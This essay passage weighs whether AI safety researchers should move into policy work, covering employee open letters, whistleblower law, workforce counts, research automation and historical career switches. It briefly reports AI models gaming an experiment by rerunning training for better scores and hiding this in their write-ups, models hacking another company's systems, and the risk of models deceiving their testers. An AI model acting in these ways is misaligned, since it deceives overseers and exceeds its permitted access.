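Six of the 13 signatories stayed anonymous, including all those who still worked at OpenAI. Nanda was the only current employee of any AI company to sign by name. He was willing to publicly defend the right to criticise AI companies, though he later declined to use that right to call for a ban.

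Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes a discouraging but usual pattern at technology companies such as Meta, Google and Twitter. The companies hired idealistic people to build in safeguards, then lost interest and cut their funding. Some of those people spoke out, and the company reorganised their team. If this order is typical, employees often speak out when they are already losing influence, so speaking out may not be the reason they have less of it afterwards.

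SB 53, a California law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026, protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. Companies may not prevent these employees from reporting, or punish them for reporting, a breach of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger connected with a catastrophic risk. Employees can report to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities, or to someone inside the company with authority over them or the power to investigate. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and update the person who made the report on their response.

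Under these provisions, a researcher who finds that a model has broken out of a test and that managers are hiding it can take the evidence to the attorney general. But the provisions don't cover newspaper interviews or podcasts, so they don't help a researcher who simply thinks the whole industry is reckless and says so publicly. The law meets part of what the "right to warn" signatories asked for, but does little for the people Buteau and Bagiński were addressing.

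### What 1,100 employees signed

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatures that day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*, and later passed 1,300, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*.

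Ten months earlier, Nanda had predicted that it would be surprising if 50 employees asked governments to stop the industry. The signatories asked for something else, so their number doesn't refute his prediction. They warned that AI companies might soon automate AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to back international work on the technology and rules that would make it possible to control how fast automated AI development advances.

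| | The stance proposed in 2025 | *Pacing the Frontier* |
|---|---|---|
| What the person says about the race | A coordinated stop would be better | Competition makes it hard for any company to slow down alone |
| What governments should do | Ban AGI, at least until people know how to build it safely | Help develop tools for controlling the pace |
| When development would slow | Once countries agree on a ban | Only if somebody later decides to use the tools |
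| Position of the employer | Probably hostile | OpenAI and Anthropic in favour |

Fortune (2026) accurately described the tools as a way to slow AI "if it ever becomes necessary". People who oppose any slowdown today could therefore sign the open letter, and some did. Dean Ball of OpenAI, who signed, said he did not know whether a slowdown would ever be needed, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. Nanda also signed, saying that coordinating a change of pace might be necessary and would need preparation, so it was obviously good to have the option.

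Other signatories wanted more. Gao wrote on the statement's website that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, thought the world might urgently need a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. But when the site listed 1,171 signatures, it had only 76 personal comments, and several of those only asked for better coordination. Nobody has established that more than 50 employees publicly called for a stop, so Nanda's prediction may still be right.

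Signing was hardly dissent, so it also didn't test whether dissent reduces influence. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

Mowshowitz quotes an early count by company, which used staff numbers from LinkedIn. About 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. These percentages understate support among researchers, because the staff numbers include people in sales, law and other jobs. Employees may speak more readily when their chief executive has already spoken out, although Anthropic also attracts people who worry about AI.

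The Axios headline refers to a prisoner's dilemma, which suggests another reason to ask for tools. In the earlier example, a company that raced got 6 even if its rival slowed down. If it got 12 instead, because it could take the rival's customers, it would race even when it was certain that the rival would slow down. Both companies would then race, though both would prefer that neither did. Public statements of goodwill can solve a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma the companies also need a way to check on each other and enforce an agreement.

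Some people dispute that the companies are in this situation. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, argued that AI had become so dangerous that a company would be right to stop alone, and that doing so would make it easier for others to follow. People who agree with Irving have less reason to wait for the tools.

Soares welcomed the statement but called it "a far cry from real candor". He objected that the opening calls a dramatically better future "not guaranteed" when many experts think AI might destroy civilisation. Mowshowitz agreed that some of the wording was soft, but argued that a call to stop would have lost a lot of signatures. Organisers of an open letter have to choose between a strong statement and a large number of signatures, and this one was written to attract signatures.

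### After the letter

Senator Bernie Sanders used the letter in August, when he wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to demand that they pause AI development. He told them that their own top scientists had called for "a pause button", Mowshowitz reports. This supports Soares's belief that politicians care what company employees say. But the signatories had asked for help developing such a button, and Sanders used their names to demand an actual pause.

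Employees spoke much more strongly in September. Nolan reports that after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, two senior colleagues still at the company backed parts of the warning. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, put the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that companies kept building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

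Hubinger and Marks are the best evidence that a safety researcher can speak bluntly and stay in the job. But both were already senior, and neither was contradicting the company's basic position, because Anthropic's leaders openly discuss the same dangers. Outsiders cannot tell whether managers listened to them less afterwards. An employee who publicly opposed the company's position on a particular bill and kept their influence would be stronger evidence.

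On 12 September, a few days after Coxon's resignation, Amodei himself argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, so that work on preventing harm can keep up. Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). Karpf was less impressed, because Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he did not want the industry to regulate itself. Researchers who work for Amodei can expect the same suspicion when they repeat his message.

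At the end of November, Amodei followed this with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposed principles for legislation and listed steps that Anthropic was taking voluntarily. One step, a delay in training its next model, was the headline news in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) counts five principles, including a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Another would place outside evaluators inside companies, with access like an employee's. If somebody else paid them, they could report what they saw without risking their careers at the company.

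The July letter probably doesn't deserve all the credit for this, because Amodei had signed it himself and Anthropic had published research in June that pointed to the same need. He gave the rapid progress of AI since the summer as one of two reasons for changing his mind. News also came out in July that OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Nolan presents temporary pauses in training at OpenAI and Anthropic as partly a response to growing concern among employees, but both companies were investigating unauthorised actions by their own models at the time, so they had good reason to pause anyway. The same events probably alarmed both the employees and their chief executives.

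Amodei also stopped well short of what Buteau and Bagiński wanted. He still considered a halt or pause "both infeasible and undesirable" (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, would rather pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. He can say so without asking a press office, but an Anthropic researcher who agrees would be contradicting the chief executive, which the July signatories never had to do.

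## Which kinds of people is the field short of, and will automation change that?

A researcher at Anthropic who wants to halt AI development has to consider how saying so would affect their job. Full-time advocates can call for a halt every day, but the field has few of them. In 2025 the head of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, counted the people working on AI governance in the United States and found, in full-time equivalents, 202.5 researchers and 55.75 advocates, or about 3.6 researchers for every advocate.

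The count took a few hours and used only LinkedIn and organisations' websites. It classed fellows and policy analysts as researchers, and communications directors as advocates. It divided managers and support staff between the two groups in proportion to how much of each kind of work their organisation did. It left out government employees, most professors and everyone who works on technical alignment. It therefore compares two kinds of policy professional and does not show how many technical researchers should change jobs.

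Outsiders can't check each decision, because the list of names is private, but the ratio holds up under some obvious changes to the count. The count also left out the ten staff of the Center for AI Policy itself, which was running out of money, and the 22 at Epoch AI. Counting the Epoch staff as researchers and the Center's staff as advocates gives 3.4 researchers per advocate. Many governance researchers also brief officials. If all of them spent a tenth of their time on advocacy, and were half as effective per hour as professional advocates, there would still be nearly three researchers for every advocate.

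Relying on job titles is a bigger weakness. When two people on an online forum classified the same list of posts about AI, one thought at least 34% were about governance, while the other thought 12% to 15% were. People are probably no easier to classify than posts, especially at a think tank where the same person writes a report and then takes it to a senator's office.

In 2025, Stephen McAleese made the best recent estimate of the whole field's size by listing AI safety organisations around the world and estimating how many people worked at each. His total was about 600 full-time technical staff and 500 others, up from 300 and 100 in 2022, so the technical share fell from three quarters to about 55%. Some of that change may be because the 2025 list was more complete, and the field has probably grown since.

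### Twenty research fellowships and seven others

In spring 2026 Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that train people for AI safety, argued that the worst shortage was of generalists, meaning people who run projects, teams or organisations rather than do research. They counted about 20 research fellowships, which they expected to train 2,000 to 2,500 people that year, but only about seven fellowships for other work, with some 300 places.

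They also drew on their own hiring and on conversations with about 30 senior people in the field. Many organisations told them that a research vacancy attracted dozens of qualified applicants. Other vacancies often attracted hundreds of applications but only zero to five people who met the basic requirements of commitment to the mission, a good knowledge of AI safety and general competence. Besides generalists, employers had trouble finding founders, communications staff, chiefs of staff and experienced operations managers.

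The number of research fellows is about twice McAleese's estimate of the entire field, but it probably counts some people more than once, because would-be researchers often go through several programmes. Many of the rest will not find a research job. The figures are good evidence that entry-level research is crowded, but a count of training places can't show how many researchers or generalists the field needs.

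Both counts come from people with an interest in the answer. Kairos and Constellation were recruiting 15 to 30 generalists for a three-month residency, and the head of the Center for AI Policy wanted the field to move people into advocacy, the Center's own work. But they also know more about hiring in the field than almost anyone else, so their reports of empty posts are believable, even if it is harder to say what follows from them.

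### Is a job that is hard to fill the best one to take?

An employer has a shortage if it can't find enough suitable people at the salary it offers. That is different from marginal value, which is how much more the field would achieve with one more person in the job. A job may stay unfilled because the pay is low or the employer wants a rare combination of qualities, even if the work matters little.

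Still, a shortage matters to someone choosing a job, because what a person adds depends on what would have happened without them. They add little in a crowded field, where the runner-up would have done nearly as well, and more in a post that would otherwise have stayed empty. The invented figures below compare an average researcher with a top one.

| | Value with this person | Value otherwise | What the person adds |
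|---|---|---|---|
| Average researcher in a research job | 60 | 57 | 3 |
| Average researcher in an empty operations post | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Top researcher in a research job | 200 | 57 | 143 |
| Top researcher in an empty operations post | 30 | 0 | 30 |

The average researcher adds ten times as much by taking the operations post, even though the research job is twice as valuable. The same post is a poor choice for the top researcher, because nobody else could produce the other 143 units of research. The table overstates the value of the top researcher's move, since its figures are based on the assumption that a brilliant researcher would run an office as well as anyone else.

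Kairos and Constellation accept much of this. They say they are deliberately avoiding a strong claim about whether generalists or researchers have more impact. They think extra researchers bring diminishing returns, "especially outside the top 10% of research talent". If McAleese's figure of 600 technical staff is about right, the top tenth is about 60 people. By this analysis, those 60 have very little reason to leave research, while the other 540 and most of the fellows have good reason to consider it.

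Hiring an unsuitable person can also do more harm than leaving a post empty, particularly in communications. John Sherman, who worked in television before campaigning on AI risk, became director of public engagement at the Center for AI Safety. The organisation parted ways with him a little over two weeks later, after clips emerged in which he told podcast listeners that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the companies' labs. Sherman said he regretted the wording. Such cases give employers reason to be strict about who counts as qualified.

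The field may also be short of communicators who are unlike researchers. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, Sherman calls for ordinary people to talk about AI in their own communities, and Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argues that worries about extinction will not bring hundreds of people to a protest, but worries about jobs and children might. The commentator Anton Leicht objects that a popular movement could drop the issue of extinction altogether and damage the experts' credibility, which he considers one of the field's main assets. Neither argument gives leading researchers much reason to become organisers, since they would be of limited use to Sherman's campaign and, in Leicht's view, should protect their reputation.

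By contrast, people who found laboratories or supervise junior researchers need to know which projects are worth doing, and few applicants have the deep technical knowledge this requires. A top researcher who also manages people well could help fill this shortage while still using most of what they know.

### How many researchers does an advocate need?

The head of the Center for AI Policy argued more generally for moving people, on the grounds that governance research changes nothing until somebody persuades a decision-maker. Its value is therefore proportional to the number of people doing the persuading, just as a surveyor is worth employing if a thousand builders will use the plans but not if only two will.

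Suppose the field's influence is A × m(R), where A is the number of advocates and m(R) is how effective each one is when R researchers support them. One more advocate increases influence by m(R), while one more researcher increases it by A times the resulting increase in m. If m is the square root of R, then with 56 advocates and 200 researchers, another advocate adds about 14 units of influence and another researcher adds about 2.

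The result depends on the square root, which nobody has measured. Many organisations have more people in support roles than in the central activity. An air force employs far more people to maintain its planes than to fly them, because a plane without maintenance crashes. If a badly drafted AI law is as useless as an unmaintained plane, several researchers per advocate could be about right. Many researchers also influence policy without advocates, for example by designing a test that a regulator or company adopts.

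The complaint about what governance researchers study is stronger. According to the same argument, most of their work makes general predictions or compares broad types of policy without commenting on any actual law, so it is of little use to an advocate preparing for a meeting. But the easiest remedy is for those researchers to choose more practical subjects or become advocates themselves, since they already understand policy. Comparative advantage implies that a leading interpretability researcher should be among the last to take on this work.

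### Two predictions about automation

Headcounts describe the field as it was when they were taken, and AI may soon do much of the work. Kairos and Constellation think it plausible that AI will take over safety research sooner than most other jobs. AI companies are trying hard to automate research, while few are trying to automate running a nonprofit or building relationships with committee clerks. People who accept this conclude that researchers should start moving now into work where humans will be useful for longer.

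Others use the same prediction to argue that researchers should specialise. If researchers' work will matter for only a few years, they should not spend those years learning another job. And as long as AI does only the routine part of research, it makes the rest more valuable.

Suppose a researcher spends four days a week writing code and running experiments, and one day deciding what to test and what the results mean. If AI takes over the coding and experiments, the researcher can spend all five days on decisions and direct five times as many projects. A day at a ministry would then displace five times as much research as before. Once AI can make the decisions too, it would displace almost none. The value of a top researcher's time may therefore rise steeply and then collapse, so the choice between specialising and also doing policy work depends on how soon AI can make those decisions.

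### What models can do in research

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures their progress by time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025, the best models had reached about an hour. The horizon is now doubling about every 3.6 months.

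The long tasks are the hardest to calibrate. The task set in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest. The best estimate of Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon was a little over five hours, but the plausible range ran from under three hours to over twelve.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the data from 228 tasks and 26 models. Tasks that take a person half an hour were hardly harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Increasing the length of task they could do from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for models than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the early progress less impressive than it looked, but not the recent progress, which has all been on longer tasks, where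 difficulty rises steadily with length.

Models do worse when nobody can score the answer automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also judged philosophical arguments less well than people did. Designing evaluations is one of the main branches of technical safety research, so the first result is the most direct evidence on whether AI can replace a safety researcher, and in late 2026 it mostly could not. But METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, when a year earlier models were clearly below it.

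In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) report Epoch AI's test of whether AI models could carry out a complete research project. Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. They had to invent a training method as good as a recently published human one they had never seen. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement. Sol's achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after Owen and Bye allowed for how much it slowed training.

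Both models also misreported their work. They repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and Fable 5 described the reruns in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol did not mention them at all in its own. Newer models that had probably seen the published method in training did better but still could not match it, so carrying out a good idea was difficult for them too.

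That experiment covered only one discovery, but models also fell short on a wider range of work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard for an employee on any task. In the research tasks, they reused existing ideas, stopped at first attempts and preferred their own output to better work by people.

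People still had to check whether the models' research was sound and worthwhile. This is consistent with a period in which good researchers' judgement becomes more valuable, but these tests can't show how long that period will last.

### How soon might that change?

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's guess that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

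Readers can't check the main argument, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The public part relies on an index of test scores, which rose 1.9 times as fast as before, but only 1.4 times as fast when models from all companies were included. Either Anthropic had scored its earlier models too low, or it tunes its models to tests less than its competitors do.

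Even people who follow the subject closely have changed their minds about how soon AI research could be automated. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Benjamin Todd extends Anthropic's internal figures and projects that its models will lead research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also expects full automation sooner than before, but he thinks a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress later, even if AI supplies unlimited labour.

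Data on everyday work inside AI companies support longer estimates. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They did well at checking training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a trained model. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such data with forecasts extrapolated from METR's chart. The forecast length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's, and the gap was widening.

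Naam's comparison is a good reason to distrust a forecast that simply extends the chart, but a weaker reason to expect research jobs to be safe for a decade, because the internal figures are also rising. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It said in September that it had already reached an earlier goal, a "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks of up to a few days (*Research acceleration*, 2026). At that point, people still set the priorities and decided which ideas to pursue. A researcher choosing a career should probably plan for human judgement to remain scarce for anywhere from about one year to several.

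### Safety research may be harder to automate

Most of the acceleration METR measured was in making models more capable, where a test score shows whether a new method works. Much safety research has no such score. If an agent reports that a model has stopped deceiving its testers, the model may have become honest or learned to deceive them in a way the test misses.

Misleading write-ups like those in Epoch's experiment would be more dangerous in alignment research. Owen and Bye caught the reruns because they could read the transcripts and compare the scores with a known result. An alignment team that receives a hundred automated papers a week would have no such result. Somebody would have to spot the unsound experiments, and a person who can do that is likely to come from the top 10%.

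OpenAI hopes that an automated researcher could work on alignment as well as capabilities. If it can, human researchers may get a lot of safety work done quickly, and those who know what to ask for will have great influence over that work. If automation improves capabilities first, the same people will have far fewer agents than they need to catch up. Either way, they will be more useful as researchers just before full automation than they are now.

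Technical researchers may need to work at a company to benefit from AI agents. According to Udinmwen's article, AI researchers spend up to $23,000 a day on coding agents. An independent researcher with an ordinary grant can't use agents on that scale, so AI raises the value of their time less than it does for a researcher at a company, and they would give up less research by moving to policy.

### Can AI do the persuading?

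The argument for moving now also assumes that policy and communication will be slower to automate, which looks doubtful for writing. In a field experiment published in 2023, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent 32,398 emails to 7,132 American state legislators. Students wrote some of the emails, and GPT-3, a far weaker model than today's, wrote the rest. Legislators replied to GPT-3's emails only about two percentage points less often than to the students'.

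AI can also change people's opinions. In experiments published in 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 language models discuss political issues with almost 77,000 people in Britain. Some ways of training and instructing the models made them considerably more persuasive but also less accurate. A safety organisation that used such a model would risk its reputation for accuracy.

Briefing notes are somewhere in between. A model can summarise a paper or compare two versions of a bill in minutes. But the models Hong tested struggled to pick out the key findings of a piece of research, which is the main task when writing for a minister who will read only one page. A policy adviser who checks and corrects the drafts can probably produce several times as many notes. A field with 56 advocates would gain a lot from that, and might need fewer extra staff than the headcounts imply.

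More writing will not remove every limit on policy work. ControlAI's campaign in Britain won most of its parliamentary supporters in meetings and very few through mass emails. If AI makes emails almost effortless to write, legislators will receive many more and may pay less attention to each, so a meeting with someone they trust could count for more. A committee also can't question a model about its own experience or hold it responsible for bad advice.

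The hardest people to replace in policy are those with good relationships and a reputation. If a researcher switches to writing policy papers, AI could be doing most of that job within a year or two, so the switch protects them from automation much less than moving into negotiation or management would. But a brilliant researcher has the least advantage in those two jobs.

### Move now or later?

A simple model can illustrate the role of timing. Suppose a top researcher, with AI's help, produces 20 units of value a year for two years, then 2 a year once AI has automated most research. Policy work produces nothing in the first year, while the researcher learns how government works, and 8 units a year after that. An average researcher differs only in producing 6 units a year before automation instead of 20.

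| Choice | Top researcher, five years | Average researcher, five years | Top researcher, if only three years matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in research | 46 | 18 | 42 |
| Move to policy now | 32 | 32 | 16 |
| Move after two years | 56 | 28 | 40 |

The top researcher does best by staying until research is automated and then moving, while the average researcher should move at once. Fast automation is therefore a good reason for many people to leave research soon, but less so for the best researchers. The top researcher should move now only if a year of policy work is worth more than about 20, the value of a year of their own AI-assisted research.

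The last column assumes that the important political decisions also happen early. Governments may settle the main rules before AI can do research by itself, or may be unable to change much afterwards. Someone who waits two years and then spends a third learning policy work would arrive too late to contribute. Even someone who moved into policy immediately would spend one of only three useful years in training, so the people best placed to use those years in government are those who already know how it works.

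The model's most doubtful figure is the 2 it assigns to the value of leading researchers' work after automation. If they are still the only people who can tell good automated safety research from bad, their work could be worth far more than that, and they should stay in research longer. The model also assumes that policy work is equally valuable every year until it stops mattering. But a serious accident could make a government willing to act for a few months, and an hour of a trusted researcher's advice could then be worth more than a month of experiments. The researcher could give that advice without changing jobs, as long as someone in government already knew to call them.

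## What happened when leading researchers changed roles?

The best-known scientists to go from research into politics are the physicists who built the atomic bomb. One of them, Leo Szilard, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and later helped build the first reactor. In October 1945, two months after the war ended, he was in Washington trying to stop a bill.

The May-Johnson bill would have created a commission to run American atomic research. According to The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the president could have put military officers in charge of it in some circumstances. The commission would have controlled all materials, plants and technical information, and a scientist who shared atomic information could have faced prison or a fine of up to $100,000. President Truman urged Congress to pass the bill on 3 October, and Andrew May, its sponsor in the House,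 allowed one day of hearings.

Szilard and others lobbied members of Congress and formed a federation with a small office and one secretary. TIME's *THE ATOMIC AGE* reported that scientists flooded May's committee with protests, and the committee began to rework the bill. May agreed to a second day of hearings, and Szilard testified. The League of Women Voters, the Farm Bureau and other large organisations supported the scientists, and Truman dropped the bill. A Senate committee then spent most of November and December learning about atomic energy, with the physicist Edward Condon as its adviser. Its chairman, Brien McMahon, introduced a new bill on 20 December, and Truman signed it in August 1946.

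The McMahon Act gave control of atomic energy, including the weapons, to five civilian commissioners. That was the scientists' main demand, but they lost on other points. The Senate added a committee through which the armed forces could influence the commission, and the president could order the commission to hand over weapons. McMahon's draft was meant to spread scientific information, but Congress tightened the secrecy rules after a spy case in February 1946, according to APS, the American physicists' society. The final Act made most information about atomic weapons secret by default and ended cooperation with Britain, which had helped to develop the bomb. Wendell Furry, a physicist who had lobbied for civilian control, said in The Harvard Crimson's *Furry Fears Military Control in Atomic Bill*, "The bill is terrible but not as bad as it might have been."

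The scientists also wanted international control of atomic energy but did not get it. The United States had about nine atomic bombs in 1946 and more than 1,000 by 1953, all built under the civilian commission.

The scientists who protested deserve much of the credit for stopping the May-Johnson bill, because Congress was rushing it through and slowed down only after they objected. They share the credit for the Act that replaced it with the groups that supported them and with officials who had their own doubts about military control. Scientists were divided over the first bill. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* notes that Ernest Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and Robert Oppenheimer all found it acceptable. But the protesters had an advantage that AI researchers lack, since the bomb had already destroyed two cities and nobody doubted its danger.

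The physicists' campaign probably took little time away from research. The wartime project had achieved its aim, and many of them were about to return to universities anyway. Szilard soon took up biology. Their success is a good argument for moving into policy work temporarily while Congress is writing a law, but a weaker argument for leaving productive research permanently.

### Hinton leaves Google

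Geoffrey Hinton did not give up much research either when he left Google in May 2023. *'The Godfather of A.I.' warns of 'nightmare scenario'* (Taylor, 2023) quotes his best-known reason, that he could not discuss AI safety without worrying about Google's business while Google was paying him. He gave a fuller answer to Lazarus (2023) in *The godfather of AI*. He was 75 and found technical work harder because he had to remember so many details. He also wanted to praise Google's record and thought people would believe him more if he no longer worked there. He had noticed, too, that he censored himself, though nobody at Google told him what to say.

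Hinton has campaigned ever since. On 16 September 2026 he briefed American senators at a private meeting that Bernie Sanders convened. Hinton said one comparison resonated with them: the Food and Drug Administration makes companies show that a medicine is safe before they sell it, and a regulator could do the same for AI models (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*).

Hinton was only slightly more hopeful after the briefing, because the senators who attended were already worried about AI, according to Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026). Everett and Gold reported that day, in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (2026), that Congress had almost no chance of acting before November's elections.

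A scientist who becomes a public figure has to defend forecasts as well as research. In October, Hinton and about 400 other scientists signed a letter calling for an international body to set containment standards for AI models that can hack. *'We're creating alien beings'* (Constantin, 2026) describes the letter and Hinton's dispute with Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, who had said that all of Hinton's predictions were wrong. Hinton replied that he was describing a risk, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. Huang was exaggerating, but Hinton did say in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, and hospitals were still hiring radiologists a decade later.

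It is hard to say how much of this depended on Hinton leaving Google. He could probably have signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk while he worked there, since the head of Google DeepMind signed it. Leaving let him give blunt interviews and answer the suspicion that he was promoting his employer's products. The senators were probably interested in September 2026 more because OpenAI's agents had recently attacked Hugging Face than because of anything he said.

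Hinton has returned to a little research. In October 2026 he said he had been discussing a 30-year-old idea for an algorithm with GPT, according to Huxiu. It took GPT minutes to design and run experiments that would once have taken him a week. He still had to choose the question and judge the answer, but AI did the detailed work that he found hard at 75.

### Bengio goes into policy and back to research

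Yoshua Bengio was 59 and running a large research institute in Montreal when he changed direction. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an open letter to the researchers he had trained, Bengio (2026) admits that he long played down warnings about AI because he loved his work. ChatGPT changed his mind, and he testified to the US Senate in July 2023 and went on to chair the International AI Safety Report.

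He then launched LawZero, a research organisation, in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists, as Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports. LawZero aims to build an AI that assesses what is true or likely without pursuing goals of its own, and that can block dangerous actions by other models. In July 2026 it published a formal safety case, a structured argument for why such a system would be safe, according to Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026). In September Canada and Germany gave it CAN$300 million, or about US$216 million, The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reports.

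Bengio's time in policy may therefore have led to more technical research than he could have done in his laboratory. The governments that funded LawZero knew him as an adviser as well as a scientist. But CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* calls him the most cited scientist alive, and he might have raised the money on his scientific reputation alone. The announcement also came two months after the Hugging Face attack, when governments were looking for something to support. And the funding does not show that LawZero's design will work on the most capable models.

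Bengio still does a lot of public work. He briefed the UN Security Council around the start of October, and wrote afterwards that Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had given speeches very similar to his. If so, the council would have heard most of the message without him. He then told researchers who put safety first to leave the frontier AI companies, which Altman and Amodei would never do. He accepts that staff there have information and resources that outsiders lack. LawZero also needs staff, so he has an interest in whether they leave.

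### Three authors of one paper

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who all worked at OpenAI, published *AI safety via debate*. They proposed having two AI systems argue for different answers while a person judges, because it may be easier to spot the flaw in a bad argument than to find the right answer unaided. Amodei now runs Anthropic, and Irving and Christiano have both worked for governments.

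Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and contributed to the method of training models on human feedback that OpenAI later used for ChatGPT. He then founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) to work on theory. METR began at ARC and may turn out to be the most influential thing ARC has produced, though much of the credit belongs to Beth Barnes, who led METR. Christiano thought of much of ARC's research but has since left. Jacob Hilton now runs ARC, according to Transformer, so the research has continued without Christiano.

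In April 2024 Christiano became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)* describes the job as designing and running tests of frontier models for abilities that matter to national security. He kept using his technical skills, but in 2025 the new administration renamed the institute and reduced its focus on safety.

He has since joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, and its safety committee. He remains a senior adviser at the government institute, but the Foundation says he will take no part there in matters involving OpenAI or in any model evaluations. The government has lost his help with the work it hired him to do. He may have more influence on the safety committee, but outsiders cannot compare his influence in the two roles.

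Irving kept doing similar work after he left Google DeepMind in 2024 for the UK's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, where he became chief scientist. In 2025 he and two colleagues published a new version of debate, designed to stop a dishonest AI from winning with an argument too complicated to check. He seems to have given up less research than the others, although he presumably spends more of his time managing people. The institute was recruiting senior researchers before he arrived, so it would probably have had a strong team without him, but perhaps it would have done less research on debate.

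Collin Burns, another technical researcher, had a much worse experience of government. Known for work on how weak supervisors could train stronger models, he became director of the American institute in 2026. The administration pushed him out after four days over his ties to Anthropic, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year as Trump's China AI fight reignites*. He didn't have time to show whether his expertise would help. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. A researcher who takes a government job can lose it for reasons unrelated to ability, such as a background at an AI company.

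### Kokotajlo and Leike leave OpenAI

Daniel Kokotajlo and Jan Leike both left OpenAI in the spring of 2024 because they no longer trusted it to handle advanced AI safely. Kokotajlo became an independent forecaster and campaigner, and Leike went to a competitor to do the same kind of research.

Kokotajlo had worked on governance and forecasting at OpenAI, so by leaving he gave up access to the company but not a career in technical research. He refused to sign the agreement that Kelsey Piper later exposed, which put at risk shares worth about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth. He kept the shares when OpenAI dropped the practice. That change is easier to trace to one person's decision than most other results in these careers, although it also took Piper's article.

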